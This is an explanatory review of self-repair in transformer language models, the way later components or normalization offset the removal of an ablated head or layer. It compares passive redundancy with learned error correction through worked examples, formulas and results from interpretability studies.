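# Self-repair in neural networks: learned error correction or passive redundancy?

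## What self-repair is and how an ablation reveals it

When researchers remove one part of a trained neural network, the output often changes less than that part's contribution would suggest, because later parts change what they do. This behaviour is called self-repair. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. Most researchers who study self-repair work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to establish which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how.

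Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described an early case in the language model GPT-2 small, where some parts took on a task only after the parts that normally did it were removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, and named it after the monster that grows new heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for much smaller parts, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, on ordinary text of the kind used in training. It is therefore well established that compensation occurs, but not why.

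### How a transformer arrives at a logit

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

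In a task used throughout the literature, a sentence first mentions that Mary and John went to a store, then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, or odds of about 35 to 1.

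A transformer has a vector for each token position, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned representation of the token, and then goes through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which brings in information from other positions in the text. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many small units called neurons. Both kinds of layer compute something from the current vector and add the result back to it. Layers don't overwrite earlier contributions, but they can cancel one by adding its negative.

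Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. An attention layer is usually described as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. They pointed out that this is mathematically equivalent to adding up a separate output from each head. Researchers can therefore isolate the output of a single head, and they can do the same for a single neuron. Anything that adds its output to the residual stream counts as a component.

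Two steps remain after the last layer. Normalization divides the vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length, which keeps its scale steady. (LayerNorm and RMSNorm, the two common versions, differ in details that do not matter here.) Unembedding then multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the outputs of the components, counting the embedding as one of them, and w for the row that belongs to the token of interest. Apart from a constant, that token's logit is

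logit = w · (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / S = w · C₁ / S + w · C₂ / S + … + w · Cₙ / S

Each term on the right is the direct effect of one component, which is what it adds to the logit while all other components stay fixed. The divisor S depends on the length of the whole sum, so the split is exact only if S keeps its value from the intact network. Researchers normally use that value to compute direct effects.

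The direct effect measures only one way a component can matter. An early head might mark that "John" occurs twice in the sentence, and later heads might use this mark to select "Mary". The early head adds almost nothing directly to the logit of "Mary", but the answer depends on it. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern in their model's early layers, which had almost no direct effect even though removing them did a great deal of damage.

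### Removing a component

Researchers use ablation to measure what a component contributes through all paths in the network. They replace the component's output with something else and let the rest of the network run as usual. Three replacements are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a built-in offset. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. This removes information that varies between those inputs, such as which name a head supplies, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it supplies a name at all. Resample ablation inserts the component's output from another, randomly selected input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) preferred this method to the other two in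 *Causal scrubbing*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also recommend replacements from another prompt, partly because these tend to keep the network closer to its normal range of internal states. However, resampling adds noise because one random replacement can act quite differently from the next, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

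All three ablations do more than remove a component's information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value itself causes, either because later components treat the input as if it were a different one, or because the replacement contradicts the rest of the residual stream and makes later computation incoherent. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement for each component that least harmed performance on the task. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the loss from this replacement was, for the median component, 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation. They attribute the remainder to spoofing. A standard ablation can thus make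 a component look considerably more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important.

### Direct effect, total effect and the gap between them

McGrath and colleagues took the terms "direct effect" and "total effect" from causal inference and defined both as interventions. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when one ablates a component and resets everything else to its value in the intact run. The total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the component and lets later components respond.

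McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects on 1,209 prompts that called for factual recall, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most prompts and most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, meaning that the logit fell by less than the ablated layer had been adding to it. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes both the component's own contribution to the logit and an input that later components may need.

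Rushing and Nanda turned this gap into a number:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, so its direct effect drops close to zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The correct token's probability relative to a token whose logit doesn't change then falls by a factor of 1.22, instead of the 1.65 expected without self-repair.

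Since the logit is a sum of direct effects, the missing 0.3 must come from changes in the direct effects of later components or in the divisor S. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) carried out this accounting in full in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In one experiment, they left the components of a small model, Pythia-410M, in place and rounded the weights of ten attention heads to a deliberately crude 4-bit precision. The ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect on the difference between the two names, but the difference itself fell by only 0.54, which leaves 1.16 logits of self-repair. When they ablated parts of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, changes in the remaining components and in normalization accounted for the corresponding gap to within 0.004 logits. Such accounts balance by construction. A positive value shows that something offset the loss, but even an accident of arithmetic could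 produce one.

The sign also needs some care. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other figures are illustrations.

| Situation | Direct effect before ablation | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later components do not respond | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Partial compensation | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overcompensation: the logit ends up higher than before | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
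| Later components break | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Partial compensation for a component that pushed the token down | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

The last two rows have the same negative self-repair value but opposite meanings. If the component originally pushed the token up, a negative value means the logit fell by more than the component had been adding. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair. Later components may have lost an input they depended on, or the replacement may have given them misleading information, as Li and Janson describe. If the component originally pushed the token down, a negative value indicates compensation. An average over many components or prompts can mix these cases, so a reader needs to know the sign of the original direct effect to interpret it.

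### Why would a network compensate at all?

A language model's components are all in place during training and ordinary use, so neither involves ablation. McGrath and colleagues therefore concluded that robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters, and asked what benefit it could bring. Compression is a partial exception. Developers often round or prune a model's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run, and Gupta and colleagues show that this can damage components much as an ablation does. But this kind of compression happens after training, too late to have shaped what the network learned.

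Dropout cannot explain self-repair in general, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it and still compensated. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step, which gives the network a reason to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues suggested, explicitly as a conjecture, that a "natural dropout" might play the same role. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that tolerates the break would perform better.

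They were less cautious about the nature of the phenomenon, writing that large language models exhibit "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations". Rushing and Nanda report that they also first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but then found that part of the effect came from the final normalization, a division that takes place whether or not anything is missing. An ablation can also put a network into an internal state that no real input would produce. Training does not ensure any particular behavior in such a state, and some of what looks like repair may be a by-product of mechanisms that exist for other reasons. Rushing and Nanda did not claim that all of the repair was a by-product, since normalization accounted for only part of it.

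"Intentionally" is loose language for a network. The dispute is over whether training favoured the compensating response because it moves the output back toward its right value. Work from 2026 still supports both views. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that appear to compensate were already pushing against the removed signal in the intact network and push less once it is gone, so nothing switches on.

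The answer matters to anyone who uses ablation to decide which components are important. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, Li and Subramani (2026) judge a set of components by how far accuracy drops without it. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads that chiefly supply the right name in GPT-2 small, the margin between the two names changed by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Someone unaware of self-repair might conclude from this that the three heads hardly matter.

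## State the two readings so that they predict different results

The disagreement over self-repair involves two questions. The first is whether any later part of the network changes what it does because a signal is missing. The second is whether training favoured this behaviour because it corrects or limits errors. Experiments on a finished model can answer the first question but rarely the second, which is about how the model developed.

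The response question and the training question are easy to confuse. McGrath and colleagues addressed the response question when they reported that one layer grew in importance after they removed another. Their conjecture about "natural dropout" addresses the training question, and it could be wrong without affecting their measurements.

### Four combinations

Suppose three heads each add 2 to the margin between "Mary" and "John". If one head is removed, the other two still add 4, and the model still gives the right name. No other component has responded to the removal, and training may have produced the extra margin for reasons unrelated to failure. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With two candidates, raising the margin from 4 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0025, even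 though the model picks the right name in both cases.

Dropout could also lead to the same three votes, because a network that spreads the answer over several heads is less impaired when one of them is off. The heads still do not respond when one is lost, so the answer to the response question is still no. But here training favoured the spare votes because they limit the damage.

Normalization is an example of the opposite combination, because it does respond to the missing signal, but only as a side effect. Removing a component often shortens the residual stream vector, so the divisor S shrinks and the remaining contributions are scaled up.

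Self-repair is true error correction only if the answer to both questions is yes. A later head might supply "Mary" only when the name is not yet in the residual stream, but training must also have favoured this because earlier heads sometimes fail. Dropout is one possible reason training would do so. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one GPT-2 head grew during further training on the Mary-and-John task, and hypothesizes that dropout helped increase the number of backup heads. The bias toward simple models may be another reason. *Simple versus Short*, a theoretical note on Bayesian statistics, argues that in one setting this bias includes a bias toward error correction while the model runs.

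### What additive voting predicts

Additive voting makes an exact prediction. Take the formula for the logit as a sum of direct effects, and replace the output Cₖ of one component with another value Cₖ′. If every other output and the divisor S stay the same, all terms but one cancel:

change in logit = w · (Cₖ′ − Cₖ) / S = change in the direct effect of component k

Self-repair is the difference between the two sides, so it is zero. The same reasoning applies to any number of components, so the effect of removing two voters is exactly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In a real run, however, S changes, so even a network of pure voters can show some self-repair until researchers subtract the effect of normalization.

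With voting, the loss of a head can still be hard to see in probabilities or accuracy. In a two-way choice with margin m, the probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The three heads in the example give a margin of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Removing one head lowers the margin to 4 and the probability to 0.982. Removing two lowers them to 2 and 0.881, so the model still gives the right name the higher probability. Removing all three lowers them to 0 and 0.5, which is chance.

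Heads that vote independently can also seem to compensate for each other when their effects are measured in probabilities. In this example, removing one head lowers the probability by 0.016, and removing two lowers it by 0.117, nearly four times the sum of the two single losses. In logits, each removal subtracts exactly 2. Voting can therefore explain why behaviour survives an ablation, but not self-repair in logits. If self-repair remains after researchers hold S fixed, some later component must have changed its output.

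### The case for voting

The idea that networks of this kind work by voting is older than research on self-repair. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied image classifiers whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block leaves half of these paths usable. VGG, an older design without skip connections, has only one path.

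Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its performance to chance. Deleting a block from a 54-block residual network usually had no noticeable effect, although deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had somewhat more. As they deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly and was still around 0.2 with ten gone. They had not switched off any layers during training. They concluded that the paths through a residual network behave much like an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer.

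However, Veit and colleagues measured error rates, not logits. Removing a block could leave the error rate almost unchanged because the remaining paths still give the correct class the most votes, or because later blocks compensate for the loss. Their experiments show that residual networks tolerate losing a block, but they don't show which explanation is right.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, later turned the ensemble view into a formula, while noting that the comparison is not exact because the paths share parameters. Let z be the input to the first block, F₁, F₂ and so on the functions that the blocks compute, and λ a number that scales every block's contribution. The output of the whole stack is then

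z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + higher-order terms

where the second sum covers every pair in which block i comes before block j. In the first sum, each block reads only the original input and adds its own contribution. This is pure voting. The second sum contains the responses of blocks to one another. Fⱼ′(z) is the derivative of block j, which describes how its output shifts when its input shifts, so each product is the change that block i causes in the output of block j.

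Self-repair follows directly from this. Deleting block i removes its own contribution along with every change that it caused in later blocks. Leaving aside normalization and the higher-order terms,

self-repair = −λ² Σ w · Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z), summed over the later blocks j

If block i makes later blocks push the answer less, the terms in the sum are negative and deleting block i produces positive self-repair. If later blocks build on block i's output, deleting it does extra damage. Under pure voting, the sum is zero. The approximation is only good when λ is small, and ordinary transformers do not scale their layers down in this way, so it predicts the sign of self-repair more reliably than the size.

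The clearest case of voting in a language model comes from factual recall. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that some heads promote facts about the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", whichever fact the prompt asks for. Other heads promote the names of countries in general, whatever the landmark. A third group does both, and the MLP layers also promote countries in general. Their contributions to "Italy" add up. Across their prompts, heads for the subject supplied 18% of the correct token's logit, heads for the type of question 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower the correct token's logit.

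Voting makes a network robust only when the total would still pass with a vote missing, and these votes leave no such margin. Chughtai and colleagues count a mechanism as additive only if its contributions differ in kind, which excludes identical copies. Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It gives one point for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3, then subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5 and passes, but if either vote is missing, it scores −0.5 and fails.

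Chughtai and colleagues found that removing each of the four groups separately raised the loss for every type of question they report, by between 11% and 714%. They blocked only the direct path from each group to the logits, to keep self-repair from hiding the effect. This measures votes well, but it also prevents later components from responding to the removal. The results show that voting is part of factual recall, and they are compatible with self-repair also occurring.

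### Erasure and repair as functions

McGrath and colleagues used a toy network to show two ways a later component can cancel the effect of an ablation. An input u sets the output x of an early component, so x = u in the intact network. A later component computes a function f, and the network's output is y = x + f. The ablation sets x to 0.

Under erasure, f = −x, so the later component cancels whatever the early one writes, and y is 0 both before and after the ablation. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. The later component therefore adds nothing in the intact network but supplies u when x is missing, so y stays at u.

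The table below shows both functions for u = 2, along with two variants. Partial erasure uses the factor of 0.7 from an example by Rushing and Nanda. Proportional repair supplies exactly the missing amount.

| Later component | Intact network (x = 2) | Half the signal (x = 1) | Signal removed (x = 0) | Self-repair after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, f = −x | f = −2, y = 0 | f = −1, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 | 2 |
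| Partial erasure, f = −0.7x | f = −1.4, y = 0.6 | f = −0.7, y = 0.3 | f = 0, y = 0 | 1.4 |
| Switch-on repair, f = 0 if x = u, otherwise u | f = 0, y = 2 | f = 2, y = 3 | f = 2, y = 2 | 2 |
| Proportional repair, f = u − x | f = 0, y = 2 | f = 1, y = 2 | f = 2, y = 2 | 2 |

Full erasure and both kinds of repair produce the same self-repair score, but they differ in what the later component does in the intact network. Under erasure, it already suppresses the answer, and it does so less after the ablation because there is less signal to suppress. Under repair, it is inactive until the signal is removed and then starts to promote the answer.

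Weakening the signal gradually also helps distinguish the two readings, but only partly. The switch-on function responds fully to any deviation, so it overshoots when half the signal remains. Erasure and proportional repair both change linearly as the signal weakens. A linear response is therefore evidence against a switch, but not against error correction in general.

Repair also needs information that erasure does not. A component only has to read x to cancel it, but it has to obtain u by some other route to replace x. In the Mary-and-John task, a backup head needs its own way of finding the right name in the sentence.

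McGrath and colleagues found behaviour that resembled both functions in the same model. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and many MLP layers lowered it less. A single self-repair score for that model combines both effects.

### What feedback can mean in a one-way network

McGrath and colleagues describe the behaviour of the late MLP layers as a negative-feedback effect, although a transformer has no loop within a single pass. Its layers run in a fixed order, so a later layer can respond to an earlier one only by reading the running sum and adding something that depends on it. Unlike a thermostat, which can switch the heating on and off until the temperature is right, a layer acts once per pass, and only the layers after it can correct the result. No layer follows the last one, so only normalization can offset the loss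 of a component there.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general version of this idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many components refine the estimate of the answer in the residual stream, bringing it closer to the right token. Several heads may be able to make the same refinement. The first head to detect a signal that the refinement is needed makes it, and probably also writes a signal that it has been made. If researchers remove that head, the original signal remains in the residual stream and a later head can respond to it.

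They offer some preliminary evidence. When they added a head's output back into its own input, some heads then contributed less, as expected if their output included a "done" signal, but others contributed more. In the Mary-and-John task, they also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the main name heads normally read, and the backups began to supply the name. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to benefit from self-repair. Some tasks also depend on a sequence of specialised heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer improves the same draft.

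If the hypothesis is right, the answer to the response question is yes, but the training question stays open. Early layers may often produce a weak or wrong draft on ordinary text. Training would then favour later layers that improve the draft, and the same mechanism would respond to an ablation. Alternatively, the "done" signal may exist only to stop several heads from doing the same job, in which case the compensation is a by-product. One way to tell is to look for correction in intact networks.

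### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

Several components often feed the same later one, and the effect of an ablation depends on how the receiver combines its inputs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an AND arrangement the receiver needs all of its inputs, in an OR arrangement it needs at least one, and in an ADDER arrangement it adds them up.

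They built toy versions of AND, OR and ADDER, each with two heads and one receiver. For AND and OR, both heads output 1. For ADDER, the first outputs 1 and the second 1.5. The receiver applies a formula to s, the sum of the heads' outputs. ReLU(x) equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column below is the loss from removing both heads minus the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

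| Arrangement | Receiver's formula | Both heads present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Joint loss minus single losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(s − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(s) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gong and colleagues call the quantity in the last column an interaction. It is zero for pure voters if one measures logits and holds normalization fixed. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, removing the three main name heads and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so independent votes alone explain the model's robustness on this task poorly. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The difference may appear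 only after one removes whatever the backup stands in for.

A positive interaction can occur without any component switching on. In the OR network of Chen and colleagues, the surviving head outputs 1 before and after the ablation. The loss is invisible because the receiver's formula has a ceiling, so this is saturation. A dormant backup would produce the same results in all four conditions, so distinguishing the two requires checking whether the surviving head's output changed. Erasure also produces a positive interaction. In the partial erasure example, removing the early component causes a loss of 0.6, removing only the later one causes a gain of 1.4, and removing both causes a loss of 0.6. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses by 1.4.

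Chen and colleagues then looked for the three arrangements in GPT-2 small. They used noising, which inserts corrupted signals into a normal run, and denoising, which inserts normal signals into a corrupted run. Noising a single input has little effect in an OR arrangement, because the other input keeps the receiver active. Denoising a single input has little effect in an AND arrangement, because the other input is still missing. They compared the results to sort the connections between components into the three types.

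They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver. For AND connections, removing two had about the same effect as removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a given receiver nearly always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea of backups. AND connections tended to come from heads with different functions. It is unclear how common each type is, because the proportions depended heavily on the search method.

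Chen and colleagues measured effects with the KL divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For the three independent voters with a margin of 6, the divergence is 0.011 when one vote is removed and 0.115 when two are removed. Restoring one vote to a network that has lost all three gives 0.43. If the threshold for an important connection lies between 0.011 and 0.43, these voters count as important in denoising but not in noising, and the method classifies them as an OR arrangement. Some of the OR connections in GPT-2 small could therefore be surplus votes.

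### Predictions for the tests

The table below lists what each explanation predicts when researchers measure logits. In a freezing test, researchers hold later components at their intact outputs during an ablation to see how much of the compensation passes through them. In a dose test, they move a signal step by step from its normal value toward the value it would have for the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a component that switches on should stay at its resting value until the signal is weak enough, while one that responds in proportion should change linearly with the signal.

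| Test | Surplus votes | Normalization or saturation | Release of suppression | Learned error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component, then subtract normalization and saturation | No self-repair remains | No self-repair remains | Self-repair remains | Self-repair remains |
| Compare later components before and after the ablation | No change | Little change in what they write | A push against the answer weakens | A push for the answer appears or grows |
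| Freeze later components during the ablation | No difference | Normalization still compensates if it stays free | Compensation disappears | Compensation disappears |
| Ablate only the component that seems to compensate | Logit falls by that component's vote | No specific prediction | Logit rises | Little change if the component is dormant |
| Ablate several components together | Loss equals the sum of the single losses | Loss can exceed the sum | Loss exceeds the sum | Loss exceeds the sum |
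| Vary the dose | Later components stay the same | Little change in what later components write | A push against the answer weakens in proportion | Response starts at a threshold, or grows steadily from near zero |
| Look at errors in an intact network | No response to the error | No consistent move toward the right answer | A push against strong signals, right or wrong | A move toward the right answer |
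| Compare training with and without random failures | More spare votes only if failures favoured them | Little difference | Little difference | Stronger correction if failures favoured it |

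## Measure the compensation and subtract normalization and saturation

The first test measures the total compensation, then subtracts the part that requires no response from any later component. Two passive mechanisms can produce this part. When an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, normalization scales up what is left. Inside an attention head, softmax can hide the loss of one input when another carries the same information.

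### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they resample-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely. For each ablation, they summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and called this sum the compensatory effect.

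When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer had been adding 1 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Early layers had little direct effect to restore, and the last layers had few layers after them that could compensate. McGrath and colleagues also fitted a line between direct and compensatory effects for each attention layer. Past layer 13 the slope was always below 1, so the compensation was incomplete.

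The fit was closest at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation was from prompt to prompt, not how large it was. If later layers always offset a tenth of each loss, the fit would explain 100% of the variance.

The kind of compensation changed with the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than before. The 92% therefore mainly reflects this weaker suppression, not one attention layer taking over from another, which is what the name "Hydra effect" suggests.

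Transformers that make predictions from tables show a similar pattern. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped one layer at a time in six such models and read off a prediction after each later layer. Performance recovered when they skipped a middle or late layer, but generally not when they skipped an early one. They attribute the recovery to layers with overlapping functions. However, they measured how well the models separated two classes, not logits, and surplus votes could produce the same recovery.

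### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B across a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection it was trained on. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads have a large effect on only a few tokens, so they also examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on these tokens too.

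Even for heads with clear self-repair on average, the amount varied greatly between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Some tokens had almost no self-repair, while on others it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so that removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. One head often had a large direct effect with no clear relation to the change in the logit, possibly because later components restored nearly all of that effect.

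They had suspected that earlier results were noisy because removing a whole layer is drastic, but the results of removing single heads were noisy too. They reject any simple rule such as "the direct effects of all late heads are 70% repaired".

At the level of single neurons, compensation may not be typical. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the direct and total effects of neurons in Pythia-12B, measured in log probability, on a prompt about a city and its country. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the total effect was usually larger. Exceptions included two neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, but Kramár and colleagues singled these out because a fast estimate of their importance had failed badly.

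In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer work in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalization can compensate for the loss of a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for some of these heads, which points to a passive cause.

### How normalization compensates

Write R for the sum of all component outputs, so that the intact logit is w · R / S. Suppose researchers ablate a head in the last layer of such a model, which changes its output by D. The vector is now R + D, and normalization divides it by a new number, S′:

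new logit = w · (R + D) / S′ = (S/S′) × (w · R / S + w · D / S)

The first term in the brackets is the intact logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the intact S. Subtracting the intact logit from both sides gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Taking away the change in direct effect leaves the self-repair:

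self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a token's logit of 15. If removing the head makes S about 2% smaller, S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling raises the logit by 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and losing the head lowers it by 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.29, or 58% of the head's direct effect, counts as self-repair even though no component has responded.

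Rushing and Nanda suggest that S usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions, especially when several of them support the same token. A modest overlap is enough. Suppose the whole vector has length 1 and a head's output has length 0.1, with a cosine of 0.25 between them. Removing the output subtracts 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 from the squared length and adds back 0.1² = 0.01, so the squared length falls by 4%, the length falls by about 2%, and S/S′ is about 1.02. If researchers replace the output with an unrelated one of the same size instead of zero, that adds another 0.01 to the squared length, and the ratio is only about 1.015.

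The measurements are consistent with this. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, again on the 2% of tokens where it had the highest direct effect. They found a ratio above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. In one head of GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

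Normalization can overcompensate for the removal of a head. In the example with a logit of 15 and a ratio of 1.02, removing any head with a direct effect below about 0.29 raises the logit. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, including on tokens that the head had supported.

The size of the normalization effect depends on what researchers measure. The logit of 15 in the example is relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, which both teams set to zero. For a choice between two tokens, the formula uses the margin between them instead of the logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average margin of 3.56 on the Mary-and-John task. Normalization is therefore a much weaker explanation for compensation in a close choice between two names than in the logit of a confident prediction.

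Normalization is also a poor candidate for error correction because it multiplies every margin by the same factor, which strengthens whichever token is ahead, whether or not that token is correct.

### The rough 30% figure

Rushing and Nanda estimated the share of self-repair due to normalization across models. They measured how the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers changed, with S held at its intact value, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalization. They then divided that remainder by the ablated head's original direct effect and clipped each result to between 0% and 100%. The average was around 30% for many layers.

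The calculation gives a share of the direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda also describe it as a share of the self-repair. These shares can differ greatly. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization accounts for 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalization explains half of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda call the figure directional because it depends heavily on how they selected tokens and capped the percentages. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restores 30% of the direct effect on each of ten tokens. It could also mean that normalization restores several times the direct effect on three tokens and makes the loss worse on the other seven. They note that their result might mean that the normalization effect is larger than the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases.

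Without the selection and the caps, the percentages became too extreme to interpret. One reason, as the formula shows, is that the boost from normalization depends mostly on the token's entire logit, so it need not shrink along with the head's direct effect. If the head in the example had added 0.05 instead of 0.5, and removing it still made S 2% smaller, the self-repair would still be 0.30, but it would rise from 58% to about 600% of the direct effect.

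### Saturation inside attention

An attention head gives a score to each token it can attend to. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the weights add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it can copy.

Suppose two tokens have the same value v and attention scores of 5, while eight others have values of zero and scores of 0. The two strong tokens each receive a weight of 0.487, so the head's output is 0.974v. If researchers mask one of them, which removes it from the calculation, the other's weight rises to 0.949 and the output becomes 0.949v. The masked token supplied half of the output, but masking it reduces the output by less than 3%. Masking both tokens reduces the output to zero, a drop nearly 20 times as large as the two single-token drops combined.

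Softmax moves the freed weight mainly to the tokens with the highest remaining scores, whatever values they carry, so the head compensates without detecting an error. If the second strong token carried a different value u, masking the first would leave an output of 0.949u and no v. The head also compensates only for changes to scores, so if researchers keep the scores and replace one token's value with zero, the output drops to 0.487v.

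Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, named this effect attention self-repair. They also showed why it misleads methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. Let sⱼ be the weight on token j and gⱼ the rate at which a logit changes with that weight. The rate at which the logit changes with the token's score is then

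sⱼ × Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over all other tokens k

When all tokens with substantial weight carry the same information, their g values are equal, so the differences between them are zero and only tokens with tiny weights contribute to the sum. In the example, the output changes by v per unit of weight on a strong token, but by only 0.013v per unit of that token's score.

Edin and colleagues looked for this in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Among the most important 1% of attention weights, they searched for cases where at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal g values. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone.

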